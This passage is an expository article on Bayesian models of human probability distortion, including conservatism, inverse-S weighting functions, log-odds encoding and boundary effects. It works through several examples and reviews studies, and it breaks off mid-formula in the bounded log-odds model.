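# Bayesian Explanations of Distortion in Human Probability Judgments

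## The distortion and the Bayesian observer

Probability distortion is a systematic difference between a probability and a person's estimate of it. When people see a cloud of dots and estimate the percentage that are black, their answers usually average more than 10% if the true figure is 10%, and less than 90% if it is 90%. Psychologists have recorded this pattern since at least the 1950s, and economists find a closely related one in how people choose between gambles.

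For most of that time researchers described the distortion by fitting curves to it. In newer theories, they try to derive the curves from the premise that the brain has only a noisy signal of any probability. They work out what a sensible reasoner would report given that signal and some expectation about which probabilities tend to occur. The reasoner combines the two using Bayes' rule, the rule for revising an expectation in the light of evidence. Its reports are distorted even though it makes no mistake. Researchers still disagree about whether this is why people's judgments are distorted, and about which version of the theory fits those judgments best.

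### What needs explaining

Studies of frequency estimation usually find conservatism, meaning that people's judgments are less extreme than the true probabilities. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) describe errors that are small when the true probability is near 0.5 and grow toward either end of the scale, with overestimates near 0 and underestimates near 1. The evidence extends beyond dots to sequences of letters and the relative durations of sounds, in experiments cited by Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*.

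The term "conservatism" comes from older work on how people revise their beliefs. In an experiment the psychologist Ward Edwards reported in 1968, one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and a second bag holds the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag, draws twelve chips from it with replacement, and gets eight red and four blue. When asked how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag, most people answer about 0.7, while Bayes' rule gives 0.97. Gershman's textbook chapter *The Bayesian Brain* includes a meta-analysis of such tasks, in which people revised their beliefs in the right direction but gave the evidence too little weight. These tasks are harder than judging dots because they require a calculation, and the two kinds of conservatism may not share a cause.

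Economists study the distortion in how people value gambles. The experimenter tells participants the probabilities instead of asking for them, and participants choose between gambles or put a price on them. Someone might treat a 10% chance of a prize as though it were 18%, and a 90% chance as though it were 82%. The curve that gives the weight w(p) for each stated probability p is called a probability weighting function, and it typically has an inverse-S shape. It rises steeply from 0, lies above the diagonal for small probabilities and below it for large ones, and rises steeply again to reach 1. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this curve part of prospect theory, their account of choice under risk. It helps to explain the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which people give up a good deal to turn a 99% chance into a certainty but care little about an equal change lower down the scale.

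In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber compare the weighting function with two curves that look much like it, one from belief-updating experiments and one from surveys about stock returns or inflation. This resemblance is a large part of the appeal of a single explanation, although similar curves can have different causes.

Any explanation must also account for exceptions. In some tasks people's judgments are too extreme, for example when they turn a numerical proportion into a picture of it. The data of Khaw and colleagues are even harder to explain, because estimates in the same task erred in both directions. Eleven people each watched 10,000 red and green rings come out of a virtual box and moved a slider to show the probability of green. The true proportion changed from time to time without warning. The group's median estimate tracked the true probability closely, and earlier researchers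 had taken such results as a sign that people are nearly unbiased in this kind of task. But some of the eleven gave estimates too close to 0.5 and others gave estimates too far from it, and these errors cancelled in the pooled data.

Khaw and colleagues compared models to see which differences between people mattered, using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower. A model with the same biases for everyone scored 299,481. The score fell only to 298,536 when each person could have a separate lean toward green or red, but to 271,144 when each could have a separate degree of conservatism or exaggeration. Because people differed in this way, a theory could fit the average person in this task perfectly and still be wrong about nearly every participant.

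### A straight line in log-odds

Two numbers are enough to describe most of these curves. The log-odds of a probability, or its logit, is log(p/(1 − p)). It equals 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99, so this scale stretches the regions near 0 and 1. In a 2012 review, Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney found that a straight line in log-odds fits the distortions in a wide variety of tasks:

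$$\text{logit}(\text{judgment}) = \gamma\,\text{logit}(p) + (1-\gamma)\,\text{logit}(p_0)$$

The log-odds slope γ sets the strength of the distortion. There is no distortion when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the rule produces conservatism in judgments and the inverse-S pattern in choices. When γ is above 1, it produces judgments that are too extreme. The other parameter, p₀, is the crossover point, the only probability strictly between 0 and 1 that people get right when γ differs from 1.

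Take γ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.5. A true 0.1 has log-odds of −2.2, the rule shrinks that to −1.3, and the judgment is 0.21. A true 0.9 becomes 0.79. If the crossover moves down to 0.4, the same two probabilities become 0.19 and 0.76, and an even chance now counts as 0.46. At 0 and 1 themselves the log-odds are infinite and the rule changes nothing, so the curve always passes through both corners of the graph. (People do report certainty, which has no finite log-odds. Khaw and colleagues recoded such answers as 0.01 or 0.99.)

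In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, Ren, Luo and Zhang (2021) used the rule to measure distortion in 22 people who tracked the share of one colour in a stream of dot displays that changed every 150 milliseconds. The distortion varied from person to person and correlated with the relative strength of two brain responses. One response was to the share itself, p, and the other was to p(1 − p), which they use as a measure of uncertainty about the share.

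The rule describes the data well, but it does not explain why a slope should be 0.6, or why it should differ between two people looking at the same dots. Some later models keep the log-odds scale and add a mechanism. One of these is the bounded log-odds model, which cuts the scale off at both ends.

### Building the observer

The Bayesian observer is a model of a person who must report a probability without direct access to it. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the model that covers most rival versions.

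It begins with a true probability p, say the share of black dots on a screen. Encoding turns p into an internal signal m by way of a smooth, increasing function F, and random noise shifts the result:

$$m = F(p) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here ε is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The same display therefore produces a different m each time it appears, and m is the observer's only information about the display.

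Decoding means inferring p from the signal m. Each candidate value of p has a likelihood, which is the probability of receiving m if that value were the true one, and a prior, which is how often the observer expects that value to occur. Multiplying the two for each candidate and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior distribution, which describes what the observer should believe about p after receiving m. When a person must answer with one number, most models assume that they give the posterior mean, because it minimizes the expected squared error.

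Unlike the observer, the experimenter knows p. The experimenter shows p many times and averages the observer's answers. Bias at p is that average minus p, and conservatism and the inverse-S pattern both describe this bias.

How much information m carries can vary along the scale. Where F is steep, two nearby probabilities land far apart as signals and the noise rarely confuses them. Where F is flat they blur together. Encoding precision puts a number on this. It is the square root of the Fisher information J(p), a standard statistical measure of how much a signal reveals about a quantity, and in this model it comes to

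$$\sqrt{J(p)} = F'(p)/\sigma$$

where F′(p) is the slope of F at p. If F(p) is just p and σ is 0.1, precision is 10 everywhere, and the average signals for 0.50 and 0.55 lie half a standard deviation of noise apart. If F is the log-odds function, its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99, so precision is some 25 times higher near the end of the scale than in the middle. People do often tell proportions near 0 and 1 apart better than middling ones, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how number sense relates to probability judgment. The step from 0.99 to 1 seems larger to them than the step from 0.50 to 0.51.

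### A worked example

The simplest case has F(p) = p and a normal prior. Let the prior have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, and let the noise have standard deviation 0.1. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the signal and the prior mean, and the weight on the signal is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances:

$$w = \frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 0.8$$

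So the observer reports 0.8m + 0.2 × 0.5 after seeing a signal m. When the true probability is 0.9, the signals average 0.9 and the reports average 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82. When it is 0.1, the reports average 0.18, so the observer shows conservatism even though its reasoning is correct.

This calculation ignores the limits of the probability scale. When the true probability is 0.9, about one signal in six would exceed 1, and the prior puts a little over 1% of its weight on values outside the range from 0 to 1.

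Woodford (2025), in *Lecture 2* of a short course on cognitive imprecision, draws two predictions from this model. First, more noise should mean more distortion. If the noise in the example doubles to 0.2, the signal gets a weight of only 0.5 and a true 0.9 comes out as 0.70. Second, the crossover should sit at the prior mean. With the original noise, an observer who expects probabilities around 0.3 judges 0.3 correctly on average and turns 0.9 into 0.78. The experiments Woodford cites in support mostly concern physical magnitudes. People misjudge the speed of a moving image more when its contrast is low, and when they reproduce a time interval, their answers shift with the average interval they have recently experienced. Those results make the mechanism credible in perception generally, but they don't establish it for probabilities.

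In the example, the simple observer's average judgments form a straight line from 0.10 at p = 0 to 0.90 at p = 1, so its error is largest at the endpoints, where the weighting function has none. It also cannot produce the over-extreme judgments that Khaw and colleagues found in some of their participants, because the weight on the signal is below 1 for any prior width or noise level. Fuller theories change the encoding, the prior or the treatment of the limits, and their proponents disagree about which change explains the distortion.

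A further difficulty is that a process with no prior can produce the same line. Costello and Watts suppose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered instances and misread each one with a small probability d. The average estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d. With d = 0.1 this is 0.8p + 0.1, which is also the Bayesian observer's line. As long as the prior mean is 0.5, the two models cannot be distinguished by average judgments in a simple estimation task. A different prior mean would make them distinguishable, because the observer's crossover moves with the prior mean while the counting model's stays at 0.5.

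### How the best estimate can be biased

The observer gives answers that are wrong on average, even though it wants to be accurate. It could remove the bias by reporting the raw signal m. Its reports would then average 0.9 when the truth is 0.9, and 0.1 when the truth is 0.1.

Reporting the raw signal would remove the bias but increase the scatter. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance of the reports. The raw signal has no bias and a variance of 0.1², so its error is 0.0100 whatever the true probability. Shrinking the signal toward 0.5 by a factor of 0.8 reduces the standard deviation to 0.08 and the variance to 0.0064. At p = 0.5 the shrunken signal has no bias, so its error is only 0.0064. At p = 0.7 the bias is −0.04 and the error is 0.0080, still lower than the raw signal's. At p = 0.9 the bias is −0.08 and the error is 0.0128, higher than the raw signal's.

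The two methods have equal error at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the prior matches the environment, about 87% of the probabilities the observer encounters fall between those points, and the average error over all probabilities is 0.0080, a fifth less than with the raw signal. The observer makes larger errors on the rare extreme probabilities but smaller ones on the common probabilities. This overall improvement depends on the prior. In an experiment where half the displays show 5% and half show 95%, an observer who kept this prior would do worse than one who reported the raw signal.

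### Averaging by truth or by judgment

For years, two lines of research seemed to contradict each other. Studies of belief revision found that people were underconfident, giving probabilities too close to the middle of the scale, while studies of calibration found that they were overconfident. Calibration studies compare how sure people say they are with how often they are right. When people say they are 90% sure, they are often right only 70 or 80% of the time.

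Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, traced much of the conflict to the way the two groups averaged their data. Researchers on belief revision averaged the judgments people gave for each true probability, while calibration researchers averaged the true probabilities for each judgment. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on the method. They then reproduced both with a model in which random error changes people's true judgments before they respond.

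The numbers from the worked example show how this happens. The true probabilities are still spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise in the signal is still 0.1. The last row adds a second source of noise, small slips between the estimate and the response, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| What the person reports | Average report when the truth is 0.9 | Average truth when the report is 0.9 |
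|---|---|---|
| The raw signal | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The posterior mean | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| The posterior mean, with slips | 0.82 | 0.87 |

A person who reports the raw signal looks unbiased to the first group of researchers but overconfident to the second, because extreme reports are partly due to chance and the true probabilities behind them are on average less extreme. The Bayesian observer looks underconfident to the first group and perfectly calibrated to the second. If the Bayesian observer also makes random errors when responding, the same beliefs look underconfident in the first group's analysis and overconfident in the second's.

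A finding of overconfidence in a calibration study is therefore not evidence against conservatism as defined here, which always takes the true probability as fixed. This trap also cannot explain the over-extreme judgments in the ring experiment. Khaw and colleagues used the forecast an ideal observer would make from the same rings as a fixed benchmark, and fitted a line to people's reports against this benchmark in log-odds. Random error in the reports scatters the points around the line without steepening it, so a slope above 1 must have another cause.

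## Priors and the limits at 0 and 1

The simplest Bayesian account of the distortion holds that people are never certain of a probability, so almost any expectation draws extreme values inward. On this account, the conservatism of the observer in the worked example doesn't depend on its expecting probabilities near 0.5.

The first of two arguments for the claim concerns the ends of the scale. No sensible estimate is below 0, so when the true probability is 0, every error is an overestimate, and the average report must exceed 0 unless the observer is exactly right each time. Likewise, when the true probability is 1, every error is an underestimate. This holds whatever the shape of the prior.

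The other argument covers the scale as a whole. Suppose that the prior matches the environment and that the observer reports the posterior mean. Its reports then vary less than the true probabilities do, because they contain only the variation that the signals reveal. The straight line that best predicts reports from true probabilities has this slope, where p̂ is the report:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{Var}(\hat{p})}{\text{Var}(p)}$$

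The ratio is below 1 for any matching prior and any amount of noise. In the worked example it was 0.032/0.04, or 0.8.

Neither argument determines the direction of the bias at every point between 0 and 1. If probabilities in some setting are nearly always about 5% or 95%, an observer who has learned this will interpret a signal of 0.2 as a noisy reading of 5%. In the rare case where the true probability is 20%, the observer's estimate will be too low. Predicting an inverse-S pattern over the whole scale therefore requires some restriction on the prior, and theorists have chosen different restrictions.

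### A stated probability as a small sample

In most experiments on gambles, the experimenter states the probabilities. Martins (2006), in *Probability biases as Bayesian inference*, argues that people treat the stated numbers only as evidence about the true probabilities. Outside the laboratory, a claim that something happens 85% of the time usually means that somebody saw it happen in 85% of some number of cases. If there were few cases, the long-run rate could easily be different. A sensible listener would therefore combine the claim with a prior, and Martins proposes that people have evolved or learned a rule of thumb that does roughly this.

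The calculation uses a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), as the prior. For the purpose of working out an average, this is like having already seen a successes and b failures. If the stated frequency is o and the listener assumes that it came from n cases, the posterior mean is

$$w(o) = \frac{a + on}{a + b + n}$$

With a flat prior (a = b = 1) and n = 8, this comes to 0.8o + 0.1. The earlier Bayesian observer and Costello and Watts's counting model produce the same line. All three therefore give 0.1 when o = 0 and 0.9 when o = 1, rather than 0 and 1.

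Martins gets a curve by letting the assumed sample size depend on the number stated. Somebody who reports a frequency of 1 in 1,000 must have checked about 1,000 cases, whereas a report of 50% could come from two. The simplest rule is to assume a sample just large enough for the rarer result to have occurred once, so n is 1/o below 0.5 and 1/(1 − o) above it. With a flat prior, the weights become

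$$w(o) = \frac{2o}{1 + 2o} \;\text{ for } o \le 0.5, \qquad w(o) = \frac{1}{3 - 2o} \;\text{ for } o \ge 0.5$$

A stated probability of 10% counts as 17%, and one of 90% counts as 83%. The curve now maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, because the assumed sample size grows without limit as the stated probability approaches either value, and the prior's influence shrinks to nothing.

One fault of this first version is that its curve crosses the diagonal at 0.5, while in choices between gambles the crossover is nearer to a third. Martins moves it to 1/e, about 0.37, a value taken from a curve that the economist Drazen Prelec had proposed for such choices. The crossover equals the prior mean whatever the sample size, so setting a = 1 and b = e − 1 puts it at 1/e. With this prior, the listener expects the better prize to be less likely than the worse one. Martins thinks this is reasonable caution, since an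 offered bet may be worse than it sounds, but the value 1/e comes from the choices that the theory is supposed to explain.

The curve is also too shallow near the ends. With the new prior, it gives a stated 99% a weight of 97%, so going from 99% to certainty adds little weight, whereas people in Allais-type choices pay a good deal for that step. A stronger prior with the same mean does not fix this. Martins gets a better result by supposing that the assumed sample size, n, grows more slowly than it should toward 0 and 1. He sets n = 1/t^γ, where t is the smaller of o and 1 − o, and γ is about 0.3. This fits the idea that people are used to drawing conclusions from few cases.

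At the extremes, though, an exponent of 0.3 distorts probabilities too much. It turns a stated 1% into more than 15% and a stated 99% into 74%. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992 to choices about gains turns them into about 6% and 91%. An exponent near 0.6 would come much closer to both values.

Slower growth also fixes a fault that Martins does not mention. In the common-ratio effect, dividing two probabilities by the same number makes people more willing to choose the larger, less likely prize. This requires the ratio of the smaller probability's weight to the larger one's to rise after the division. Under the simple rule, it rises only on the upper half of the scale, although Martins says it does so on both halves. With the flat prior, the weight for 40% is 0.89 of the weight for 50%, and dividing both probabilities by ten lowers that ratio to 0.81. With γ at 0.3, the ratio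 rises from 0.92 to 0.95.

Prospect theory cannot explain why some people switch their choice between two gambles when one is only described differently, but the changing sample size can. Suppose a gamble offers an 85% chance of winning 100 and a 15% chance of winning 50, and the experimenter splits the 85% chance into a 5% chance and an 80% chance of winning 100. In Martins's account, the most extreme probability in the gamble sets the assumed sample size. The split moves that probability from 15% to 5%, so the listener infers different chances. People may even prefer a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12 to a plainly better gamble with a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12. Martins attributes this to the same cause.

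Martins extends the idea to several other errors, with less success. People who are told that a group contains 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and then read an uninformative description of one member, tend to say that the person is equally likely to be either. The formula with a flat prior and γ of 0.3 turns the 30% into 42%, which is over halfway to their answer. When people judge the chance of winning both stages of a lottery with even odds at each stage, they say 45% on average, when the right answer is 25%. If they were unsure of the chance p of winning each stage and had a flat prior over it, the answer would be the average of p², which is a third. That is still below 45%, so Martins has to suppose that people also suspect the two stages are linked. Explaining conservatism in tasks like Edwards's bags of chips requires another assumption, that people allow for the evidence being mistaken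 or deceptive.

Martins acknowledges designing the theory to agree with known biases, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that people reason this way. Martins's stated aim is to show that the biases are reasonable, leaving open whether another theory describes behaviour better. The theory also relies on people doubting what somebody else has reported. A person who looks at a cloud of dots has no report to doubt, so for the theory to apply, they would have to be treating their own glance as the small sample.

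### Measuring the prior instead of choosing it

Fennell and Baddeley (2012), in *Uncertainty plus prior equals rational bias*, start from the same premise, that a stated probability always leaves some uncertainty and that the best response is to combine it with prior information. They argue that any reasonable prior will then lead people to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. They also ask which prior a person should use, and consider an informative prior, built from experience of how often things happen, and an ignorance prior, for someone with no relevant experience.

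Statisticians disagree about which prior represents ignorance. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on mental sampling, describes three. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used the flat prior, Beta(1, 1). Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), comes from requiring that the answer not depend on the scale used to measure the probability. Haldane's prior approaches Beta(0, 0).

The choice of prior affects the distortion. If a listener treats a stated 90% as nine successes in ten, the flat prior gives 0.83, Jeffreys' prior gives 0.86, and Haldane's gives 0.90, so there is no distortion with Haldane's. The claim about "any reasonable prior" therefore has to exclude Haldane's, at least when the evidence is a count of successes.

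According to Fennell and Baddeley, each kind of prior has a serious drawback when used alone. The informative prior can introduce bias. If experience has left someone with a Beta(10, 10) prior, equivalent to twenty earlier cases split evenly, the stated 90% becomes 0.63, which is a large error if this situation is unlike the earlier ones. The ignorance prior is safer but inefficient. Because it ignores past experience, its estimates are more affected by chance variation in small samples than they need to be.

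They solve this by using both priors and letting the evidence determine the mixture through Bayesian model comparison, which compares how probable each prior made the observed evidence. The Beta(10, 10) prior gives five successes in ten a probability of 0.20, while the flat prior gives every possible count a probability of 0.09. If the two priors start with equal weight, a statement of 50% raises the weight on the Beta(10, 10) prior to 69%.

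The informative prior gives nine successes in ten a probability of only 0.024, so its share drops to 21%, and the combined estimate is 0.79. Experience therefore strongly influences only the statements that resemble it. The mixture is nearly as efficient as the informative prior when conditions are familiar, and it remains nearly as robust as the ignorance prior when they are unfamiliar.

The prior probabilities need not be equal. In the doctoral thesis *An Expected Utility theory that matches human performance*, which also develops the weighting function, Fennell (2012) varies both the prior probability that the context is new and the listener's confidence in the statement. Adjusting these two values can help the theory fit different people and situations, so a strict test would have to fix them in advance.

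Fennell and Baddeley, unlike Martins, took their informative prior from outside the choice data. They used internet blogs to estimate how probable good and bad outcomes generally are. For the thesis, Fennell searched two blog indexes, Technorati and Blogscope, for long lists of concepts together with words for good and bad.

The theory also uses priors to account for the difference between gains and losses, which prospect theory fits with two separate weighting curves. Good and bad things occur with different frequencies in experience, so people have different priors for them and infer different probabilities from the same stated 30% chance. Fennell and Baddeley report that the combined prior reproduces all the major features of the distortions in earlier experiments.

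Blogs are a questionable record of how often things happen, because people write about what strikes them. It is also unclear why people facing a lottery in a laboratory would use a prior about good things in general. An experiment would support the theory better if it changed people's experience of good outcomes and then found the predicted change in how they treat stated probabilities.

### What the limits do on their own

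A third version requires only noise and the limits at 0 and 1, without a peak in the prior. Noise can make a true share of 2% look like 12%, but an equal error in the other direction would give −8%, which is impossible.

Take an observer with a flat prior and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and suppose that the signal is 0.05. If the scale had no limits, the posterior would be a normal curve centred on 0.05, and the estimate would be 0.05. But about 31% of that curve lies below 0, where no probability can be. The observer cuts that part off and rescales the rest, and the mean of what remains is

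$$0.05 + 0.1 \times \frac{\phi(0.5)}{\Phi(0.5)} = 0.05 + 0.1 \times \frac{0.352}{0.691} \approx 0.10$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. (The limit at 1 is too far away to matter here.) The estimate has doubled, although the observer had no reason to expect 0.10 more than 0.05. A signal of 0.95 becomes 0.90 in the same way, and a signal of 0.5 stays where it is.

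Averaging over many noisy signals gives the bias at each true probability. The table compares the result with Martins's first rule and with the earlier worked example, which had a bell-shaped prior and ignored the limits.

| True or stated probability | Bell-shaped prior, limits ignored | Flat prior, limits respected | Martins's rule, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
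| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The limits mainly distort values near them. This distortion almost disappears by 0.3, which is three standard deviations of noise from 0, whereas the bell-shaped prior shifts every value except 0.5. More noise would extend the distortion further toward 0.5. The distortion is largest at 0 and 1, but Tong and colleagues object that the weighting function shows no distortion there.

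The limits affect how much estimates vary as well as their bias. In the middle of the scale, two signals 0.1 apart lead to estimates 0.1 apart. Near 0, signals of −0.05 and 0.05 lead to estimates of 0.06 and 0.10, which are only 0.04 apart. Repeated judgments of the same small probability should therefore vary less than repeated judgments of a probability near the middle of the scale. The observer with the bell-shaped prior shrinks all signals by the same factor, so its estimates vary equally across the scale.

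In *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions in Noisy Inference*, Bedi, de Hollander and Ruff (2025) base their theory on this effect and argue that a limit can act at two points, encoding and decoding. In encoding, a system with limited resources need not use any on impossible values, so the noise cannot carry a signal past the limit, which they describe as truncating the likelihood. When the true value is 0.05 and the noise is 0.1, a signal confined this way averages about 0.10 before the observer draws any inference. In decoding, the signal may land anywhere, but the observer gives impossible values no prior weight, which truncates the posterior. The example with the signal of 0.05 is of this kind. In the general model of Tong and colleagues, the noise is unbounded, so a limit can truncate only the posterior.

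Both effects push judgments inward, so they are hard to separate using average answers. They could differ in how quickly they adapt. A person who hears about a new limit can allow for it in the next judgment, but Tong and colleagues note that researchers generally assume encoding adapts more slowly.

### Adding new limits

If limits cause the distortion, a new limit should create a new distortion. Bedi and colleagues tested this in three preregistered experiments, and in each one every participant completed all the conditions. In the first two, 71 and 69 participants put a value on risky lotteries. In the third, 59 participants estimated probabilities in a perceptual task. The experimenters created the new limits by explicitly telling participants the range of possible probabilities. The first experiment had one new limit, at 0.5, and the other two had limits at 0.34 and 0.66. The experimenters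 also varied the noise by presenting probabilities as easier or harder fractions.

If an observer knows whether a probability is above or below 0.5, the theory predicts a jump in the estimates at 0.5, where the standard curves are smooth. With a flat prior and noise of 0.1, signals of 0.45 and 0.55 would ordinarily produce accurate estimates. But if the observer knows that the first probability is below 0.5 and the second is above it, the estimates become 0.40 and 0.60. Each half of the scale should then have its own small inverse-S curve.

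People's responses followed this pattern: they were lower just below each added limit and higher just above it. Bedi and colleagues call the result a double distortion when there is one added limit and a triple distortion when there are two. In the first experiment, the limit at 0.5 shifted the same people's valuations of lotteries by about 15%. In both kinds of task, harder fractions raised responses near 0 and lowered them near 1. Responses also varied less near the limits.

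The effect of harder fractions supports Bayesian accounts in general, since more noise also increases distortion for an observer with a bell-shaped prior. Enke and Graeber approach the same question by asking people how unsure they are. The added limits are more informative, because neither a single weighting function carried from task to task nor Costello and Watts's counting model, with its fixed rate of misreading, predicts a jump at 0.5 that appears when the instructions change.

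A movable prior could also explain the double distortion. Someone who learns that a probability lies below 0.5 may expect it to be around 0.25, and a bell-shaped prior centred there would also pull estimates of 0.45 downward. But that prior would leave the scatter of the responses the same at every point within the range, whereas the responses varied less near the limits.

Bedi and colleagues say that earlier models of noisy inference cannot explain this link between distortion and variability. That claim is too strong for the natural limits at 0 and 1. If people represent probabilities as log-odds with constant noise, the same noise that moves a report by 0.10 at p = 0.5 moves it by only about 0.02 at 0.95. Models in which people count remembered instances also predict less variable answers near 0 and 1. But these models would have difficulty explaining the behaviour around the added limits.

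The added limits also allow a more mundane explanation. People who know the permitted range may avoid answers outside it, even when their impression falls outside it. If the truth is 0.45, the noise is 0.1, and a person replaces every impression above 0.5 with 0.5, the answers average 0.43 and vary less than before. That shifts them in the predicted direction, but a little under a third as far as a truncated posterior would. This explanation is most plausible for the perceptual task, where people report the probability itself. It is less plausible for lotteries, where people give a value, and the double distortion appeared there too.

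The limits at 0 and 1 cannot make estimates more extreme. With a flat prior, cutting off the posterior always moves its mean toward the middle of the permitted range. This account therefore does not explain why some people in Khaw and colleagues' ring experiment gave judgments that were too extreme, unless they expected extreme probabilities to be common.

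## Probabilities represented as log-odds

The limits at 0 and 1 disappear if the mind represents a probability by its log-odds. That scale runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so noise cannot push a signal past either end. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, use this idea to explain how people price lotteries. The idea also offers an explanation for the straight line that Zhang and Maloney found in so many data sets, and it relates the line's slope to noise and expectation.

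### Deriving the slope

Take the observer from the first worked example and move both its signal and its prior to the log-odds scale. A true probability p now produces a signal m that is centred on logit(p) and has normal noise with variance σ². The observer expects log-odds to follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². The posterior is then normal too, and its mean is

$$\gamma m + (1-\gamma)\mu, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

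The observer converts this value back into a probability and reports it. Because the signals average logit(p), the log-odds of the reports average γ logit(p) + (1 − γ)μ. This is the linear rule, and its crossover is the probability whose log-odds are μ.

A prior variance of 2.25 and a noise variance of 1.5 give a slope of 0.6. In this example, the prior is centred on even odds, so μ = 0. A true probability of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20, which shrink to 1.32, so the observer reports about 0.79. A true probability of 0.01 has log-odds of −4.60, which shrink to −2.76, so the observer reports about 0.06. This is equivalent to raising the true odds to the power 0.6, which turns 99 to 1 against into about 16 to 1 against.

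Unlike the earlier observer's errors, this observer's errors shrink to zero as the true probability approaches 0 or 1, as they must to match the weighting function. A true probability of 0.001 becomes 0.016, and 0 stays at 0. Relative to the true probability, however, the error grows as the probability approaches 0. The observer's estimate is six times too large at 0.01 and sixteen times too large at 0.001.

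The rule is slightly inexact if people report the posterior mean of p, as most models assume. Converting the posterior mean of the log-odds back into a probability gives the posterior median of p. The posterior mean of p is closer to 0.5 because the probability scale compresses the outer part of the posterior. When the signal matches the truth, for example, the mean is 0.75 where the median is 0.79, and 0.08 where the median is 0.06. The reports still fall close to a straight line in log-odds, but its slope is about 0.5.

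More noise flattens the line. If the noise variance doubles to 3, the slope falls to 0.43 and a true probability of 0.9 produces a judgment of 0.72. Noise cannot raise the slope above 1, though, so it doesn't explain judgments that are too extreme.

### Why the mind might use this scale

The best-known argument for a logarithmic scale comes from Weber's law, which holds that people's ability to tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Ten dots and twenty dots are about as easy to tell apart as a hundred and two hundred. A code that records the logarithm of a quantity with constant noise has this property, because equal ratios become equal distances. *Combining Symbolic Cues with Sensory Input and Prior Experience*, a study of how people judge distances, describes a further advantage of such a scale, which is that a Bayesian observer's estimates follow a power law, another long-standing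 regularity in perception. For probabilities, this means that judged odds are a power of the true odds.

Tong and colleagues use Weber's law to derive something close to log-odds. Suppose an observer looks at N dots, of which pN are black and the rest white, and records the logarithm of each colour's count. To judge the share of black dots from a single number, the observer needs one that rises with the black count and falls with the white count. If the two colours have equal weight, the natural choice is the difference between the logarithms, log(pN) − log((1 − p)N). N cancels, leaving the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

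A pure logarithm would make a count of zero infinitely distinct from a count of one. Tong and colleagues therefore add a small constant α to each count, which gives

$$F(p) = \log\frac{p+\beta}{(1-p)+\beta}, \qquad \sqrt{J(p)} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{p+\beta}+\frac{1}{(1-p)+\beta}\right)$$

where β = α/N and σ is the noise in the difference. Encoding precision is still highest near 0 and 1, but it is now finite there. With α = 1 and 100 dots, precision at 0 is about 26 times its value at 0.5. With only ten dots it is about 3 times that value. This smoothing brings back the limits of the scale, since F(0) and F(1) are now ordinary numbers.

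Tong and colleagues offer this only as a possible motivation, and it suits dots better than lotteries, because someone who reads "90%" has no two counts to compare. For stated probabilities, Khaw and colleagues rely on evidence about which values people confuse. In log-odds, 5% and 10% lie 0.75 apart, while 40% and 45% lie only 0.20 apart, so people should confuse the second pair more often. The economists Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin found that people do compare two fractions more accurately when both are near 0 or near 1 than when both are near a half. Many codes that are finer near 0 and 1 would predict this result. Khaw and colleagues also cite a finding by Eckert and colleagues that the ease of telling two relative frequencies apart depends on the ratio between their odds, which points more specifically to log-odds.

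### The bounded log-odds model

Zhang, Ren and Maloney (2020), in *The bounded rationality of probability distortion*, keep the log-odds scale but argue that the mind can represent only part of it at a time. Real frequencies cover a wide range; those of different causes of death, for example, span six orders of magnitude, according to *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*. In a Medical Xpress news article (2020), Maloney compares the brain to a microscope with variable magnification, which can show a wide field coarsely or a narrow one in detail.

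The model begins by converting p to log-odds, λ(p), and cutting off whatever lies outside a lower bound Δ⁻ and an upper bound Δ⁺:

$$\Gamma(p) = \min\big(\max(\lambda(p),\,\Delta^-),\,\Delta^+\big)$$

It then stretches or squeezes the chosen range to fit an internal scale that runs from −Ψ to Ψ:

$$\Lambda(p) = \frac{\Psi}{(\Delta^+-\Delta^-)/2}\left(\Gamma(p) - \frac{\Delta^-+\Delta^+}{2}\right)$$

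Zhang and colleagues treat this internal scale as an imperfect memory. A person might store 0.5 on it and retrieve 0.63 or 0.48, and the noise is equally large everywhere on the scale. The narrower the chosen range, the farther apart neighbouring probabilities are on the scale compared with the noise.

Next, the model moves the stored value toward a fixed anchor Λ₀, and moves it further when the probability is more uncertain:

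$$\Lambda_\omega(p) = \omega_p\Lambda(p) + (1-\omega_p)\Lambda_0, \qquad \omega_p = \frac{1}{1+\kappa V(p)}$$

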